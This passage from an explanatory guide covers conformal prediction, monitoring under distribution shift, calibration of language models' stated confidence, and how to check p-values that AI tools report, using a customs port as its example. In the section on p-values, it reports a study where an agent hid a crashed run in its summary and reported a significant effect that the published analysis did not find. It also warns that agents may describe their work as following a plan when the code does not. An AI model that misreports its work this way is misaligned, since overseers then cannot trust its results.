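4. Add and subtract that margin for each new container. A prediction of 12.05 tonnes becomes a range of 11.2 to 12.9 tonnes.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new container's error together with the 99 old ones, from smallest to largest. If the new container is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It falls within the margin if it takes one of the first 90 places, which happens 90 times in 100. In general, with n held-out errors and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

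This argument holds whatever the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, though a bad model gets a wide margin. It does require exchangeability, which means that the 100 containers were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one unchanging stream of trade meet this condition, but it may fail when the margin is calibrated on summer containers and applied to winter ones.

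The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of 99 containers. The port has only one set, and if the errors in that set happened to be small, the margin will be too narrow for as long as the port uses it. The coverage of a particular margin is typically between 83% and 95% with 99 errors, and between about 88% and 92% with 999.

A further limit is that the guarantee covers the stream of containers as a whole and not each kind of container. One-fifth of the port's consignments come from first-time shippers. If the ranges contain the true weight for 95% of regular shippers' containers and 70% of first-timers', overall coverage is

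0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%.

The tool meets its guarantee exactly but misses almost a third of the weights that inspectors probably care about most. Prediction sets for categories can miss even more. Because 98% of consignments are clean, a tool that always returned the set "clean" would exceed its 90% target but miss every consignment that contained contraband.

The port can reduce the problem by calibrating each group, or each true label, separately. For first-time shippers, it would calculate the margin from first-time shippers' errors alone. It needs at least nine of these errors for a 90% margin and at least 19 for a 95% margin. With exactly nine, the 90% margin is the largest error. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes coverage by group as a practical compromise. *The limits of distribution-free conditional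 predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can promise 90% coverage for every individual container without assumptions about the data.

### Noise in the outcome and lack of data

A predicted probability of 60% can be based on very different amounts of data. Suppose 300 of 500 past consignments on an old route contained contraband, and so did three of five on a new route. Both give 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 64% for the old route and 23% to 88% for the new one.

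On the old route, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is noise in the outcome, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Opening more consignments of the same kind won't reduce it, though adding a new feature such as an X-ray scan might. On the new route, much of the uncertainty comes from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Opening more consignments would reduce it, so an officer with time for a few extra inspections would learn more by using them on the new route.

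Partnership on AI's *Requirement 5*, from its rules for criminal risk scores, calls for tools to show this distinction. A 60% estimated risk of reoffending should count for more if its range is 55% to 65% than if it is 30% to 90%. Developers can estimate such a range with the bootstrap. They draw many new training sets from the original one, with some cases repeated and others left out, train a model on each and record how much the predictions for one person vary. Partnership on AI notes that the range is still relative to the training data. If police recorded some groups' offences more often than others', every resampled dataset would contain the same bias.

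For quantities, an ensemble of models can report both parts. Each member predicts a value and a variance for the noise, and

total variance = average of the members' noise variances + variance of their predictions.

Suppose five networks each estimate a noise variance of 0.25. For a familiar kind of container, they all predict 12 tonnes, so the total variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5 tonnes. For an unfamiliar kind, they predict 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 tonnes. The variance of those predictions is 2, so the total variance is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5 tonnes. This works only if the networks give different predictions for unfamiliar cases, but they may all make the same mistake.

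Many common methods estimate only the noise in the data, not the uncertainty that comes from having too little of it. An error range that omits this second kind may not widen for an unfamiliar case, so a buyer should ask which kinds of uncertainty the range includes.

### How the guarantees fail and how failures appear in monitoring

A calibration test or a conformal guarantee applies to cases like those used to produce it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 95% intervals from 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. When the test cases resembled the training cases, the conformal methods' intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Harder tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and a power station's output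 on its hottest days. In these tests, the average share of true values inside the intervals fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval, and no method was reliably better than the rest.

**Cases unlike the training data** cause different problems for different kinds of model. A model made of decision trees gives the same prediction and the same range for everything beyond the last value at which it learned to split. If the training data for the port's tool included no declared weight above 28 tonnes, the tool would treat a 40-tonne container much like a 28-tonne one. A Gaussian process, another kind of model, widens its ranges with distance from the data, but in some of the tests it achieved full coverage only with ranges twice as wide as the entire spread of true values. The twelfth method could withhold a prediction, and it did so for 98% of cases in the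 datasets that required extrapolation. Withholding predictions is reasonable if someone else is ready to handle those cases.

During monitoring, the port may be able to detect this failure before any outcomes arrive by counting consignments with a feature value outside the training range or a category absent from the training data. It should also track how often the tool withholds a prediction. A rise in either count is a reason to send cases to a person, and an error range that stays constant despite such a rise is another warning sign.

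**Changed conditions** are harder to detect when the inputs still look normal. Lawal and colleagues describe a roadside air sensor that was trained on readings up to the end of November and then used through the winter. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide. At the port, smugglers might stop under-declaring weight and start hiding goods in refrigeration units. Their consignments would look ordinary in the tool's data, and only inspection results would reveal the change.

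Input monitoring can also raise alarms that are a poor guide to how much a model's reliability has fallen. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated 90% prediction sets on records from the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on later ones. Coverage barely changed for a model that predicted the sales office, but it fell from 91% to 14% for one that predicted payment terms. Three standard tests for changed inputs flagged all eight tasks, and their results were almost unrelated to how far coverage fell. In the worst-affected tasks, the prediction sets shrank as coverage fell, so a user who monitored only their size would have concluded that the models had become more certain.

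Lee found that models relying heavily on one feature tended to lose the most coverage, especially when that feature's values rarely recur, as with a document number. Across 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this reliance and the loss of coverage was 0.85. The correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks, and Lee describes the proposed warning threshold as exploratory. The finding is a good reason to check for identifier-like features before deployment, but their absence is not a reason to trust a tool.

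Remedies for changed conditions have limits too. One method that keeps adjusting its prediction sets as outcomes arrive restored much of the lost coverage, but in one task it did so by listing at least 74% of the 459 possible answers. Recalibrating on old data can make probabilities less accurate, as Hekler and colleagues found for one recent image model on heavily distorted pictures. After a large change, the port needs recent labelled cases and may need a new model.

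**Small subgroups** can have unreliable probabilities or ranges even when the overall figures look good. In Lawal and colleagues' milder tests, coverage for the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 points below the average. The port can see this only if it splits the reliability table and the coverage rate by route, shipper type or cargo, and small counts make the results noisy. Even if a 90% range has the right coverage for a group, four or more of 20 containers will fall outside it about 13% of the time. Six or more would fall outside it in only about one in 90 such groups, so that many misses would justify an investigation. If the port checks many groups, a few will reach any such threshold by chance, so it should check those again on new cases before changing the tool.

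**Wrong labels** distort the check. Suppose 75 of the port's top 100 consignments contained contraband, but inspectors missed a fifth of them and recorded only 60. The tool's average score of 0.85 was then 10 points too high, not 25 as the records suggest, and recalibrating it to 0.60 would make it 15 points too low. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard recalibration methods treat every label as correct, so they match scores to whatever the labellers recorded. The reliability table can't reveal the problem because it uses the same labels. The port would have to send a random sample of consignments for a second, independent inspection and count the disagreements.

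Missing labels cause a similar problem. The port normally opens mainly high-scoring consignments, so it rarely learns what the low-scoring ones contained. Opening some of the lowest-scoring consignments at random would fill the gap, but it would take many openings. If the tool's 1% estimate is right, the port should find about two loads of contraband in 200 openings, compared with about one if the true rate is 0.6%. Telling those rates apart would take several thousand openings, though 200 would be enough to detect a rise to 5%.

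## Checking the confidence a language model states

A reliability table also works for a language model if someone records a confidence figure with each answer and later finds out whether the answer was right. A user can get this figure by asking the model for it, reading the probabilities the model computes for its words, or repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agree. These methods can give different figures for the same answer.

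### Three ways to get a figure

Suppose the port has a chat tool read each shipper's company records and decide whether the shipper is a front company. The easiest way for the officer to get a confidence figure is to add a line to the prompt asking for the probability that the answer is correct. The model then writes, for example, "90%". This produces a figure with any model and any question. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training on text teaches a model to imitate how people talk about confidence, without teaching it how reliable such statements are. The figures do resemble human ones. In a test reported in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem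 in text before answering.

The confidence a model states also depends on how the prompt is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats each stated value as a single noisy observation, so an officer might reasonably ask more than once and average the answers. Asking for a number is also safer than asking for a word such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models translated probability words into numbers and back. Most were consistent, but a few produced results indistinguishable from chance. An analyst who needs the terms in Directive 203 can convert the number using ODNI's table.

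The second method uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product

p(answer) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

If the tool can answer only "yes" or "no" and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8, that number is a usable confidence figure. The probability of a longer answer is harder to interpret. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, however good the evidence for it. Taking the 20th root restores 0.95 and makes long and short sentences comparable, but the result is not the probability that the sentence is true. The model also splits its probability between sentences that mean the same thing, such as "it is a front company" and "the firm is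 a shell".

This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. Michael and colleagues couldn't get usable probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek. They also found that reasoning in text distorts the probabilities. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it gives C a high probability even if the reasoning was poor.

The third method puts the same question to the model several times, with its usual randomness switched on. It needs no special access, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one. If the answers are free text, someone must first group them by meaning, or have another model do it. Semantic entropy then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form it is

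H = −Σₖ sₖ ln sₖ,

where sₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose seven of ten answers mean that the shipper is a front company, two that it is an ordinary subsidiary, and one that the records don't settle it. H is then about 0.80. If all ten answers meant the same thing, H would be zero.

A tool's repeated answers can agree because they are all correct or because they all contain the same mistake. If the shipper's file contains a forged certificate, the tool may accept it in all ten runs and give the same wrong answer each time, with an entropy of zero. Asking several different models gives only limited protection, because they can make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors were correlated across three models. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four leading models made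 similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches.

Researchers disagree about which confidence figure is best. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) favours token probabilities because they don't depend on the model's ability to report on itself. But Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The models had reasoned in text first, which distorts token probabilities, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on one measure and badly calibrated on another. They want evaluators always to name the measure they tested, and buyers should require the same of suppliers.

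### What tests with an answer key have found

Michael and colleagues published their plan before running the study, which made it harder for them to report only convenient results. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models, all from 2024 or 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 59%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

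The researchers designed a test, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was about 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81% when it was 92%. Their stated confidence changed with difficulty, but much less than it should have.

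The five reasoning models did far better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other six models. On average, the reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence and were right 54.2% of the time, while the others stated 66.5% and were right 52.8% of the time. However, the margin in each LifeEval question indicates how hard the question is. A company file has no such indicator, so the 0.94 may well overstate how reliable the reasoning models' stated confidence would be there.

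ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from early 2026. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. Always guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

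Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. This is thin evidence that accuracy and calibration differ, because both models' Brier scores round to 0.103. Stronger evidence comes from lower in the ranking, where five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, some of them despite reasonable accuracy. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of the newest. Within the GPT-5 family, the setting with the least reasoning scored 0.141 and the standard setting 0.117, but the highest setting did no better than the standard one, at 0.121. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but a single person is too small a sample to show how people in general compare.

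A buyer can't assume that a newer model states better probabilities, and developers' documents are unlikely to show whether it does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe this as an illustration rather than a full survey. An earlier report, on GPT-4, did include calibration results.

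### Why models overstate their confidence

Part of the explanation is statistical. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as questions get harder, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s. But noise alone wouldn't make models overconfident on average across a balanced mix of questions, and researchers have proposed several other causes.

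Training and testing reward guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". A developer who selects models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

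Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also affect the confidence a model states. People rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce answers they rate highly. If people prefer an assured tone, the training rewards that tone. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less well calibrated after it, even when accuracy improves. They also report that a chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

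Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has more mixed effects. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way on mathematics. Its calibration error fell slightly on mathematics, from 34% to 32%, but rose from 47% to 52% on other subjects. The reward did not depend on the confidence the model stated, so there was no reason for that confidence to become more accurate. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, blame the broader practice of scoring each answer separately in training, which lets a model give incompatible answers to related questions without penalty.

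Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of inflated confidence inside two open models with about three billion parameters each. They had each model answer factual questions and state its confidence. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one and asked again for the model's confidence. In some cases, the model stated much lower confidence in the right answer than in its own wrong one. The researchers compared the model's internal activity with the wrong and right answers, and traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing these components' connections eliminated 74–79% of the internal preference for high confidence figures over low ones.

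Adjusting the ten most important components reduced calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. In the second model, a milder adjustment left more calibration error (0.06) but gave a better Brier score, so the adjustment with the lowest calibration error did not produce the most useful confidence values. The result held in a model with seven billion parameters, but commercial models are much larger, and adjusting them this way requires access to their internal workings.

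### Rewarding honest probabilities

If ordinary training ignores the stated figure, a natural remedy is to score it. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is an example. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a version of it. If the model states probability p, its reward is 2p − p² when the answer is right and −p² when it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward is

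q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is largest when p equals q. A model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 by stating 0.7 and only 0.45 by stating 0.9.

The training reduced calibration error on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%. The researchers also trained a model to insert a warning marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Combined with a second check on the model's internal activity, the marker triggered a further search of the evidence for 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 128 of 848 for the untrained version.

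Wang and colleagues got a smaller gain from the same reward. It reduced calibration error from 34% to 14% on mathematics, the subject used for training, and from 47% to 31% on other subjects. Before training, the model stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in 20. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so low figures were seldom rewarded and stayed rare. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

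To fix this, the researchers added an earlier stage of training on example answers with confidence figures spread evenly across the scale. Combined with the same reward, this reduced the calibration error to 9% on mathematics and 18% on other subjects. That is a large improvement, but an 18% error is still a problem for anyone whose questions differ from the training set.

Most users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can try the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), which has the model propose rival answers and state its confidence in each. Suppose the tool gives 90% to "front company", 70% to "ordinary subsidiary" and 40% to "dormant firm under new owners". Only one can be true, yet the figures add up to 200%. Dividing by the total reduces the first to 45%. The method exposes a model that agrees with whatever answer it is asked about,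 but users still need to check the corrected figures on questions with known answers.

### When there is no answer key

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with short, known answers. Analysts may instead ask what a group intends to do, or which of several accounts of an event the documents support best. It may be years before anyone knows the answer, and several answers may be defensible. Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that defining either for open-ended writing is an unsolved problem.

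A single confidence figure for a whole memo is especially hard to interpret. A "90%" at the end could refer to a typical claim, the main conclusion or the whole text. If a memo makes ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) cites recent work in which calibration problems persisted in long documents and in questions with several answers. It notes that one figure may not be enough to judge how reliable each claim is.

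Forecasts are closer to an analyst's work, and they can be checked once the outcomes are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared three models with the combined forecast of the Metaculus community on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.16 and 0.18, and the community's was 0.08. On the 414 questions that the study labels clean, presumably because the models were unlikely to have seen the outcomes in training, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Always stating 50% would score 0.25. The models tended to overestimate how likely events were, and events they gave about a 50% chance usually happened less than half the time. In the World Cup study, the four models made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration, so a user who switches to a model with similar answers would have to check its confidence again.

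Newer models made the opposite error in one test. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol biological hypotheses, such as whether a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain kind of cell. Each hypothesis came with up to 16 results from related experiments, some much more relevant than others. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75. But the probabilities they gave were too low on average, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

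The researchers call this underconfidence, a term that could mislead an officer, because a model that gives 10% to hypotheses that turn out to be true 40% of the time is too sure that they are false. One cause may be that the models didn't know the researchers had made exactly half the hypotheses true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to each new result, and the order of the results affected their answers. An officer can check whether order affects an answer by shuffling the documents and asking again.

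Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model with proper scoring rules, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. To test whether the benefit carried over, they trained a version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Its stated probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. This suggests that a model trained to state accurate probabilities on quiz questions might give suitably cautious probabilities about front companies but still be poor at identifying them.

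In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. They excluded eight that the model or mathematicians had settled before it stated its probabilities, and five that were badly worded, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied about 54 successes among these, but it settled nine.

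| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The ranking was still somewhat useful. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems, this is promising but not firm evidence. The way the list was made probably also exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates most likely to be solved will pick many for which its probabilities are too high. The port would run the same risk if it asked its tool for the ten shippers most likely to be front companies and treated the probabilities as accurate.

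*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Panels of simulated experts, run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimated success rates on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. Calibration error contributed only 0.006 to GPT-5.1's Brier score of 0.129, and most of the rest came from variation that the estimates didn't explain. But the panels had full information for this test, and 95% of the scored tasks came from one of the three sets.

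None of these studies tests the kind of judgement that Directive 203 covers, such as inferring a rival's intentions from human sources, some of whom may be lying. The biology test is probably the closest, since it involves conflicting evidence of unequal relevance, but that evidence came from published experiments, not from people trying to deceive. The results differ this much even for good models on serious questions, so an agency has no sound basis for assuming that a model stating 90% confidence will be right 90% of the time in the agency's own work.

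### Testing the tool on the user's own questions

A user can find out by keeping a log. For its tool that reads company records, the port could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the form of the question. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that calibration varies across models, tasks and prompts, so results from different set-ups don't belong in one table.
2. Split each answer into claims that someone could later find true or false, and have the tool state a probability for each. "The shipper has no premises at its registered address" will do, but "the shipper is suspicious" won't.
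3. Save the claims and probabilities before anyone investigates.
4. Have someone who can't see the probabilities judge each claim, or a random sample if there are too many. Checking only the claims that led to a seizure would make the tool look better than it is.
5. Put the results in a reliability table, grouped by stated probability.

Suppose the tool stated 90% for 50 claims and 35 were correct, or 70%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

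0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.13,

which is roughly 57% to 83%. (The Wilson method, which is better for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%, gives 56% to 81%.) The interval excludes 90%, so the tool is overconfident. If its figures were right, 35 or fewer correct claims out of 50 would occur less than once in 10,000 such logs. But the interval just includes 80%, so the port can't yet rule out that the claims are good enough for a decision that needs four in five to be right. With 200 claims and the same share correct, the interval would narrow to about 64% to 76% and settle the matter.

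This calculation treats the 50 claims as independent. If 20 of them rest on the same company register, an error in the register would make all 20 wrong, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. Taking one claim from each file is a simple precaution.

The port should also compare the groups. Suppose the tool stated 60% for another 40 claims, of which 26 (65%) were correct. Its "90%" claims would be hardly more reliable than its "60%" claims. Replacing 90% with 70% would make the stated confidence accurate on average, but it wouldn't help an officer decide which claims to check. Sampling agreement might better separate reliable claims from unreliable ones, and the port can test this by running both methods on the same logged questions.

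If the higher-confidence group proves more reliable, the port can recalibrate the stated figures as it would a predictive model's scores. Igoe and colleagues found that Platt scaling brought calibration close to that of their specially trained models. The port should also decide in advance what it will do when a figure is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that confidence is useful to the extent that it guides action, such as searching for more evidence, asking for clarification or declining to answer.

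Some claims will never be confirmed or refuted. For these, the port can reorder the documents or hint at a different suspicion in the prompt, and see whether the tool's answer changes. It can also have the tool judge each step of its argument separately in a new session. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing errors that they reject when given the same step on its own. An answer that changes under these checks deserves less confidence than the tool stated. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong, so an analyst has to judge the evidence directly in either case.

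## Checking a p-value that an AI tool reports

A p-value is easier to check than a language model's stated confidence, because anyone who has the data and the code can repeat the calculation. Repeating it catches invented numbers. However, most of the errors researchers have found in AI analysts' p-values occur when the code runs correctly but uses the wrong test, or when the tool reports one result out of dozens it tried.

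### Which outputs have a p-value

Much of what an AI tool produces doesn't test a null hypothesis, so it has no p-value.

| Output | P-value? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "First-time shippers carry more contraband than others" | Yes | The p-value, the size of the difference and its confidence interval |
| "Consignment 4,417 has a 0.8 chance of containing contraband" | No | A reliability table that covers scores like this one |
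| "This container weighs about 12 tonnes" | No | A prediction interval |
| "Seizures will rise next quarter" | No | A probability, and the tool's record on earlier forecasts |
| A summary of a shipper's company file | No | The source passage for each claim, and the error rate in a checked sample |

Feature rankings can also come with p-values, which a later section covers.

A supplier whose contract requires a p-value for every consignment could still produce one. It could take "this consignment is clean" as the null hypothesis and report the share of clean consignments that score at least as high. In the port's records, 40 of the 9,800 clean consignments fell in the top score band, so every consignment in that band would get a p-value of about 0.004 or less. Of the consignments in that band, 40% were clean, even though such a low p-value looks like strong evidence against them. The officer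 needs to know what share of consignments with such scores are clean, and the p-value doesn't show that.

### Whether the code produced the number

The port can check this by rerunning the code in the session log, as the first section described. Even without the data, a reader can often recalculate a p-value from the other figures in a report. For example, a reader can recalculate the p-value for the first-time-shipper result from the 60 finds in 2,000 consignments and 140 in 8,000.

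Some of the best evidence on invented results comes from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, a study by Wu, Fu and colleagues published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 records of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and took the reference answers from an earlier published analysis of the same records. The agent only proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan in another nine, and followed a plan the researchers had written in the last nine.

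Seventeen of the 18 analysis runs finished. The researchers compared each summary with its log line by line, and the numbers matched in nearly all of them. In one run the script crashed, and the agent fixed it, ran it again and reported the new result without mentioning the crash. In another, the agent reported a significant drug effect where the published analysis had found none. The researchers list this as either a hallucination or an over-interpretation.

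So invented numbers seem to be uncommon when an agent runs real code, though this evidence comes from one agent working on one cleaned dataset. Repeated runs can still disagree. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a language model attempted the same textbook hypothesis-testing problem 100 times. It chose the right test every time, but its test statistic, p-value or critical region was accurate in only 72% of runs.

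### Whether the hypothesis came before the data

A valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. That guarantee applies to a hypothesis that someone chose without looking at the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that the guarantee can fail even if nobody is deliberately trying to get a good result. If an agent looks at the data, tries a few versions of the analysis and then settles on one, the data have already influenced which hypothesis it tests.

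Suppose the port uses five routes with identical rates of contraband. If a tool picks the routes with the highest and lowest observed rates and tests whether those rates differ, it will get a p-value below 0.05 about 29% of the time, because it has picked the most different of the ten possible pairs.

The problem is worse when the tool uses the data to create the groups. Suppose 100 containers of a single kind have weights that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. If the tool sorts them into a heavy half and a light half, the heavy half will weigh about 3.2 tonnes more on average. An ordinary t-test will give a p-value far below one in a billion, even though there is only one kind of container. The test is valid only if the groups were chosen without using the weights, and the tool used the weights to choose them. Clustering software does the same with many features at once.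 If it sorts shippers into "types" partly by declared value and the tool then reports that the types differ significantly in declared value, the p-value is meaningless.

One remedy is to let the tool explore half of the data and then run a single test on the other half. The port should divide the data by shipper, so that no shipper appears in both halves. A test on the second half can show whether heavy containers hold more contraband than light ones. Testing whether the two groups differ in weight would still be uninformative, because dividing any set of containers at 12 tonnes produces groups with different weights.

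Researchers often guard against this kind of searching by preregistering, which means recording their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration fails for research that relies on a language model, because anyone can run, inspect and revise the analysis as soon as the model is available. A dated plan therefore doesn't prove that nobody tried the analysis first. Its remedy is to preregister for a model that doesn't exist yet. The port could do the equivalent by writing down its hypothesis now and testing it on next quarter's consignments.

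A plan helps only if the code follows it. In the clinical study, the agent's two best plans led to some of its worst analyses. One script crashed because it treated eyesight as a set of categories when the plan called for a continuous measure. The other included a variable that its plan had ruled out. Someone has to compare the plan with the model formula in the code, since the agent's description of its work may match the plan even when the code doesn't.

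### Whether the test fits the data

A test can be unsuitable for several reasons, and the code will usually run anyway. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents 425 hypothesis-testing tasks built from real economic, biological and medical data. Each task gives an agent a question and a dataset but does not say which test to use. GPT-5.4 correctly decided whether to reject the null hypothesis 92.9% of the time on the easier tasks and 58.3% of the time on the harder ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

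The scores were lower still when the p-value also had to be close to the reference value. If the right answer is 0.03, for example, the scoring accepts anything from about 0.008 to 0.05. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 64.7% on the easier tasks and 30.5% on the harder ones. This stricter score probably overstates the errors somewhat, because it can count a reasonable choice of test as wrong. Miao and colleagues accept that more than one test may be defensible for the same task. Newer models may also do better.

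The researchers trained their own small model for these tasks and examined its 213 remaining failures. In 78 of them it had set up the statistical model or study design wrongly, and in 65 it had mishandled flawed data. The researchers found no separate errors in calculating the p-value once those choices were fixed.

**Outcome type and outliers.** One task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the purity of the sample. A few extreme values dominated the data. GPT-5.4 identified them but still fitted a linear regression, which gave a highly significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant relationship. The port would face the same choice with declared values, where a few very expensive loads can decide the result. The right method also depends on the type of outcome. Contraband is a yes-or-no outcome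 and suits logistic regression, while the time until a shipper's first offence needs a method that can handle shippers who haven't offended yet.

**Independence.** The port's p-value of 0.0004 for first-time shippers treats every consignment as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that each shipper sent five consignments, and that the outcomes for one shipper's consignments have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of

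1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2,

where m is the number of consignments per shipper and ρ is the correlation. The standard error grows by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5, and the p-value rises from 0.0004 to about 0.017. With larger or more closely related groups, the result would disappear.

Wu and colleagues found that the agent rarely checked such assumptions unprompted. The reference analysis used a Cox model, which estimates how each variable affects how quickly an outcome occurs and assumes that this effect stays constant over time. The assumption did not hold for several important variables. The agent mentioned it in one of the 27 runs and tested it in none. When the researchers later told the agent to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs. Users can therefore get much better checking by listing the checks in the request.

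Agreement with an earlier analysis doesn't show that either one is right. Here, both the published analysis and the agent's analyses failed to allow for several records coming from the same patient.

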